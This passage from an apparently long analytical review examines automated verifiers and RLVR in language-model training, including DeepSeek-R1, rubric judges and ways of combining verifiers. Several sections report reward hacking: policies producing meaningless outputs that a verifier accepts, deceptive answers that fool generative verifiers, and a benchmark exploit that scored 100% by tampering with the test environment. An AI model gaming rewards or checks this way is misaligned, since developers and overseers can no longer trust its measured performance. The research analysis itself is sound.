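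*DeepSeek-R1* gives no scores for these attempts and cautions that their failures don't prove the methods can't work. It reports that process reward models were useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not useful enough to justify the extra computation in large-scale training. Guan and colleagues had also warned that tree search requires a lot of computation. Still, R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to reason well without process reward models or tree search. It often checked its own work and tried other approaches within a single long answer, which provides some of the benefits of tree search without a separate search algorithm.

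DeepSeek's results are more consistent with Guan and colleagues' view on the importance of verifiers. DeepSeek's researchers attribute R1-Zero's success to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation. They found two kinds of verifier robust against reward hacking: rules, and a language model that compares an answer with a reference answer. The starting model also mattered. Early attempts with 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, although a later run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics succeeded. The framework barely covers the starting model's effect because it takes that model as given.

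R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, and the model followed instructions poorly. For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added SFT and a final stage of reinforcement learning with several verifiers. They still used rules to score reasoning tasks, but used reward models to score the helpfulness and safety of answers to general questions. They applied the model-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

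This last stage raised DeepSeek-R1's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges chatbot answers, from 75.6 to 92.3, but raised its AIME accuracy only from 78.1% to 79.8%. To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had an earlier model compare pairs of answers using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the Arena-Hard gain may partly reflect R1 learning which answers score well with that prompt.

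DeepSeek assigned a verifier to each prompt according to the prompt's dataset. This is much simpler than the routing system Guan and colleagues propose, which would analyse each instruction and choose verifiers for it. DeepSeek also left out tasks it could not check, including mathematical proofs.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes RLVR as removing the need for human feedback. RLVR does remove the need for human preference comparisons, but it still requires a source of reference answers or tests. DeepSeek had a model write tests for programming problems, then used correct submissions to remove faulty tests and incorrect submissions to find tests that caught real mistakes. For R1's first round of SFT, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style. A language model followed their examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results.

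### Which verifiers developers combined in 2026

By 2026, developers were extending reinforcement learning to tasks such as writing and research reports, which have no single correct answer to check against. Many used rubrics, which list the criteria for a good response to a particular prompt. A language model usually judges whether the response meets each criterion. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes rubrics as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks.

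*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model that outputs a single number. Instead, the policy acts as the judge, using a rubric to reason about a response, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. According to the report, this needs only a small set of human annotations. Because the same model does both jobs, the policy and its judge may share blind spots. The loop in the original framework improves only the policy, so it doesn't capture this joint training.

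The developers of *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used a wider range of verifiers:

- Rules check logic, code and instruction following.
- A model checks answers in science and mathematics. In a test on an internal model, this gave results 2.0% better on average than a standard program for comparing mathematical answers.
- For tasks without a checkable answer, another model compares each response with a fixed reference response and estimates how likely it is to win.
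- A language model with a rubric grades research reports, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

This resembles Guan and colleagues' recommendation to use different verifiers for different tasks. Other developers apply several verifiers to the same output, so how they combine the scores matters. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learns to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. A language model grades each prediction on five criteria, for a total between 5 and 25. A program also checks some predictions and scores them either 0 or 25. The two scores count in a ratio of 9 to 1.

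If this is a weighted average, a prediction that gets full marks from the judge but fails the program-based check scores 22.5, while one that gets 20 from the judge and passes the check scores 20.5. With these weights, a prediction with a high score from the judge can beat one that is verifiably correct, even though the developers describe the check as an objective anchor that reduces reward hacking.

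*Cowork-Gym* (2026), which generates simulated work environments for agents, also combines program checks and a language-model judge by weight, but it caps the score if the agent breaks a "red-line" constraint, however well the agent does otherwise. This is stricter than averaging the scores but more lenient than multiplying them. The system tests each verifier on a reference solution and on deliberate failures before using it.

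There is some evidence that combining verifiers helps, and a second verifier seems most useful on tasks the first can't check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment that used correctness checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The mixture worked better than either type of reward alone. This is consistent with the Tülu 3 result, because the reward model there judged mathematics problems that already had a reliable check.

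Some researchers would rather avoid verifiers for open-ended tasks. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* argues that a language-model judge passes on its biases, and that combining many criteria into one number hides which part of the response was good. Its method shows the rubric to a teacher version of the model and trains the model to imitate the teacher. No verifier scores the responses during training, but people or models still have to write good rubrics.

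### What happened to the name

RLVR has become a common term for training on tasks with checkable answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* has a section on it, *Step 3.5 Flash* uses the term for its own model's training, and *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* credits the method with much of the recent progress on such tasks.

"Verifier engineering" has had much less influence as a name. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* cites the proposal, two years after it appeared. Other authors use the similar phrase "verification engineering". It is in the subtitle of *VerIF* (2025), a paper on training models to follow instructions, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses it for choosing checks for an agent that works in a loop. The guide's ranking of these checks includes compilers, tests and language-model judges, but its "gold standard" is review by a human expert, whereas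 verifier engineering is meant to replace most human checking.

One likely reason for the difference is that RLVR names a specific method. Lambert and colleagues released it with code, data and trained models, and DeepSeek then showed what such rewards could achieve. Verifier engineering covers almost every post-training method, so a developer can follow its advice without using the name.

The meaning of RLVR has also widened. Lambert and colleagues defined it with a deterministic check, but Step 3.5 Flash's developers also use the term when a model judges science answers. The label "RLVR" therefore no longer shows whether a program or a model gave the reward, which affects how easily a policy can exploit the reward. Guan and colleagues record this difference in their classification as the source of the verifier.

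## Can automated verifiers be trusted as a training signal?

Automated verifiers can improve a model a great deal, but a verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicts how well it will work in training, where the policy may learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Guan and colleagues hoped to make the judgements reliable by combining several verifiers. Later experiments support combining verifiers when each checks something the others check badly, but give little support to pooling several weak judgements on the same question.

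### The argument from weak verifiers

*Search, Verify and Feedback* claims that several weak verifiers can together give a reliable result. It bases this claim on probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, which studies when a learner can be confident of reaching a low error rate, but it offers no proof.

The simplest way to combine verdicts is a majority vote. Suppose three verifiers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

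0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

If three verifiers are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. With five such verifiers, this rises to 94.2%. But if the three verifiers always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time. Real verifiers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 10% of answers fool all three, and their other mistakes are independent. If each verifier is still right 80% of the time overall, the majority is right 86.9% of the time. Adding more verifiers with the same blind spot could never raise this above 90%.

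In PAC theory, boosting builds an accurate rule out of many rules that are only slightly better than chance, by training each new rule to concentrate on the examples that earlier rules got wrong. A developer who combines existing verifiers doesn't train them this way, so boosting's guarantee doesn't apply. Weaver, the method in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), gives some verifiers more weight than others, which helps when their accuracy differs but can't correct a mistake that every verifier makes.

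Training also pushes the policy towards mistakes that the verifiers share, because a wrong answer gets the full reward if it fools two of the three verifiers and nothing if it fools only one. A vote that was 89.6% accurate on the original model's answers may therefore be much less accurate after a thousand training steps.

### Dividing the work between verifiers

Guan and colleagues list three problems in combining verifiers: covering every kind of instruction, routing each instruction to suitable verifiers, and integrating results that conflict. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a system called RewardAgent with a part for each problem:

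- For coverage, it adds two checkers to an ordinary reward model. One finds the factual claims on which two responses differ and gathers evidence about them. The other writes and runs short programs to test constraints such as a length limit.
- For routing, a language model reads the instruction and decides which checkers to use.
- For integration, a judge adds the scores together with equal weights.

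Each system had to pick the better of two responses. The reward model alone averaged 56.5% accuracy, and RewardAgent, which used GPT-4o mini for its other parts, averaged 72.5%. The table shows results by benchmark. The RM-Bench and JudgeBench pairs test factual correctness, and the IFBench pairs test whether a response follows the constraints in its instruction.

| System | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
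|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model plus a language model's score | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| RewardAgent | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| RewardAgent with ideal routing | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 |

The first row comes closest to testing the weak-verifier claim. Pooling the reward model's score with one from GPT-4o mini gives an average of 57.7%, barely better than the reward model alone. When Peng and colleagues used the weaker Llama 3 8B instead of GPT-4o mini, the average was 52.5%, worse than the reward model alone. The same language models were much more useful when given something specific to check and a method for checking it.

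Routing mattered most for the Llama version. Ideal routing raised its JudgeBench score from 52.9% to 73.1%, so a poor router can limit the benefit of good checkers.

Peng and colleagues also used the Llama version to choose preference pairs for DPO from a 7-billion-parameter model's own answers. Before DPO, the model scored 54.8 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Training on pairs chosen by the reward model alone lowered the score to 51.6, while training on RewardAgent's pairs raised it slightly from 54.8 to 55.3. However, the researchers chose all the pairs before training began, so the model could not adapt to RewardAgent's mistakes.

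Reinforcement learning does give the policy that opportunity, and many of the same researchers used it in *VerIF*. Their method uses code to check an instruction's hard constraints (length, format and keywords) and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to judge soft ones such as style. Each part returns 0 or 1, and the reward is the average.

A preliminary test shows why code and QwQ-32B work well together as verifiers. When the worse of two responses broke only hard constraints, code picked the better response 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B 31.5%. When it broke only soft constraints, code was right 13.2% of the time and QwQ-32B 48.1%. Using both gave 61.3% for hard constraints and 48.1% for soft ones, about as good as the better verifier in each case.

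Training with this reward raised the IFEval score of Tülu 3's SFT version from 68.4 to 84.5, above the finished Tülu 3 model's 79.7. The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the reward:

| Reward during training | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints, hard ones unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
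| Code for hard constraints, soft ones unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

The full combination did best on IFEval and Multi-IF, which tests multi-turn conversations. On CFBench, which covers a broad range of constraints, the model scored one point higher when the hard constraints were left unchecked. The difference may be noise, but it contradicts the paper's statement that removing any part made the model worse. Verification with code alone did badly, partly because about 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft.

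The choice of judge mattered almost as much as the code checks. Replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model that doesn't reason at length, lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points, while leaving hard constraints unchecked lowered it by 8.3. But QwQ-32B ran on eight GPUs, and computing rewards took about 80% of the time for each training step. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained to imitate QwQ-32B needed only one GPU, and training with it produced an IFEval score of 80.0.

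The results from RewardAgent and VerIF are consistent with the earlier evidence that a second verifier helps most on tasks the first can't check. This benefit differs from the one in the weak-verifier argument.

### When a verifier rejects correct answers

A verifier can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. If a verifier accepts one wrong answer and 86 of 100 correct answers, its recall is 86% and its precision is 86/87, or about 99%.

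Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the precision and recall of three widely used programs that compare a mathematical answer with a reference answer. They used GPT-4o to label whether the answers really matched, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. All three programs had a precision of about 99% or higher. Huang and colleagues report an average recall of 86% for the three programs, but their detailed results show this figure only for the simplest one, which mostly compares strings of text. The two programs that interpret mathematical notation had average recalls of 92% and 93%.

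False rejections typically involved correct answers in an unexpected form, such as 45° where the reference answer was π/4. Recall was lower on answers from stronger models, which solved harder problems with more complicated answers. Recall fell to between 35% and 58% on a dataset of general science questions.

False rejections can turn a correct answer into a negative example. Suppose a model gives four correct answers and the program rejects one because of its form. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives the rejected answer an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58 each. The model may learn to avoid the unusual form, which does little harm, but it may also learn to avoid the reasoning that led to the answer.

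Huang and colleagues tried to recover these wrongly rejected answers with a hybrid verifier, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter language model rechecks the answers that a rule-based program rejects. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each verifier and averaged its scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The average rose from 41.0 before training to 55.0 with the program alone and 57.3 with the hybrid, which added about a quarter to the training time. More training didn't close the gap between the two. The program therefore produced most of the improvement despite its false rejections.

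### When the policy exploits a verifier

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small language model for verification. They also tried general-verifier, which other researchers had already fine-tuned for the task. The table gives precision and recall on the answers the program had rejected, followed by the best average each policy reached in training.

| Model added to the rules | Precision | Recall | Policy's best average |
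|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 |
| Small model, not fine-tuned | 68% | 49% | 57.3 |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 55.6 |
| general-verifier | 90% | 86% | 57.0 |

Fine-tuning improved the small model on both measures but made it a worse training signal. After about 450 training steps, its rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades for the same kind of answers fell. The policy had learned to produce certain meaningless outputs that the verifier accepted as correct, and training collapsed. On another mathematics dataset, training with the fine-tuned verifier led to a score of 55.5, compared with 58.7 with the rules alone. The policy also exploited the verifier on the science dataset.

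Guan and colleagues had warned of this problem, citing evidence that the usual measures of verifier quality correlate only weakly with results on later tasks, and had called for more systematic evaluation. A static test contains answers from ordinary models, so it may include none of the strange outputs that a policy learns to produce when it trains against a verifier.

Huang and colleagues tested verifiers for such weaknesses directly, using 13 kinds of deceptive answer on 471 problems. All the generative verifiers, which write text before giving a verdict, accepted some of these answers. Even the small model that had worked well in training accepted more than 20% in several categories. The researchers suggest that the policy they trained was too weak to find these flaws. If so, the score of 57.3 is no evidence that the verifier would be safe with a stronger policy. Larger verifiers were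 usually harder to fool, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics still accepted 12.0% on average, ten times as many as the general model of the same size.

Discriminative verifiers, which give a verdict directly, did much better. Both versions of one, xVerify, accepted at most about 1% of deceptive answers in the main categories. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with the larger version, the verifier's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the policy's AIME accuracy was still rising when training ended. They argue that text in an answer can steer a generative verifier's written reasoning, which a discriminative verifier doesn't produce. This is plausible, but xVerify also had different training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of its design.

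A more robust verifier may not be enough in the long run. After testing several kinds of reward for coding agents, the Qwen Team (2026) concluded in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward function remains effective as the policy becomes more capable. They propose continually improving the verifier along with the policy, which makes verifier engineering less scalable than it first appears.

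### Answers that are harder to check

Most training sets for mathematical reasoning consist of problems with numerical or other short answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad et al., 2026) introduces a dataset of about 249,000 problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. The same answer can be written in many forms, so comparing it with a reference answer is much harder.

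They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on this dataset, called the Principia Collection, and on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems with mostly simpler answers. The table shows the model's average score across several mathematics and science benchmarks, which was 13.3 before training.

| Verifier | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 28.7 | 16.3 |
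| general-verifier (1.5 billion parameters) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier mattered little on DeepScaleR but a great deal on Principia. Training on Principia with general-verifier left the model worse than before, although the verifier had agreed with human annotators on 82.7% of a set of difficult comparisons. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 12.5% to 0.4%, which looks like a collapse. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can seriously damage training. That goes a little too far, since GPT-OSS-120B was also imperfect, agreeing with the annotators 95.2% of the time. Whether the policy can find and repeat the verifier's mistakes probably matters more.

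The Principia results also show how hard it is to get independent judgements. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the problems, produced the reference answers by majority vote among eight attempts, and was then the best verifier. A mistake in its mathematics could therefore affect both the reference answer and the reward. The improvement was still real, because the trained model also did better on existing benchmarks whose answers came from other sources.

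### Can AI agents write the verifiers?

Writing a verifier by hand for every task would be slow, and hand-written verifiers have flaws too. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts the flaws found in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Developers who reviewed 1,699 of its tasks flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. A later check of the reviewed version, the 500-task SWE-bench Verified, found 26 tasks whose tests accepted wrong solutions. One exploit scored 100% on this and two other benchmarks without solving any tasks, by interfering with the environment in which the tests ran.

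Veritas has a coding agent write the verifier from the task description and the starting environment, before anyone has attempted the task and without a reference solution. It gives the coding agent a list of the evidence the verifier will have, a library of rules that tasks often leave unstated, and nine principles for writing good checks. For example, if an agent attempting the task claims to have cancelled a booking, the verifier should check the database for the cancellation.

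Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own verifiers, after removing tasks where they found the official verdict unreliable. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and counted a missing verdict as a mistake. When all the systems used the same language model, Veritas beat seven general-purpose agent systems on all four benchmarks that involve running code or acting in an environment. Its kappa ranged from 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, to 0.79 on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. With GPT-5.6, however, OpenAI's own coding agent did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where a comparison was possible.

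The generated verifiers were usually too strict. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, a much lower recall than that of the answer-checking programs in mathematics. Adding checks can make this worse. If a correct solution has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent checks, it has only a 60% chance of passing them all. When Zhang and colleagues removed the nine principles, the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct work, and kappa on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25.

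Nobody has yet trained a model with these verifiers, and most of the attempts used to test them were artificial, such as a reference solution with one line missing. Their agreement with official verdicts has therefore been shown only in static tests, the kind of evidence that misled Huang and colleagues about their fine-tuned verifier.

### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

Training on one kind of checkable answer can help with another. Aggarwal and colleagues used Principia problems to train a version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that could already reason at length. None of the Principia answers were numbers or multiple-choice options, yet the model's accuracy rose from 71.9% to 81.1% on the 2024 AIME and from 53.7% to 57.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. All these tasks have definite answers, so the gains may not extend to tasks without them.

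The evidence for open-ended tasks is more mixed. Training with VerIF raised the Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges chatbot answers, from 7.9 to 22.0. But the score of a second model, which DeepSeek had trained to reason, fell from 16.6 to 15.5. Tülu's gain also isn't clear evidence of transfer from checkable tasks, because QwQ-32B rewarded qualities such as style during training.

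Another approach is to train a judge on tasks with checkable answers and also use it on tasks without them. Aggarwal and colleagues did this with a language model, using its comparisons of several answers as rewards for the policy. They report that this worked better than conventional reward models and rule-based rewards, including on instruction-following tasks with no reference answer.

They argue that conventional reward models are prone to reward hacking because they don't reason before giving a score. This seems to conflict with the finding that written reasoning made verifiers easier to fool. The difference may be that xVerify only had to decide whether two answers matched, while a reward model has to judge the quality of a response without a reference answer. Reasoning may help with that harder judgement and still give the policy more to exploit. Such exploitation is also harder to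 detect on open-ended tasks, because an independent grader has no reference answer either.
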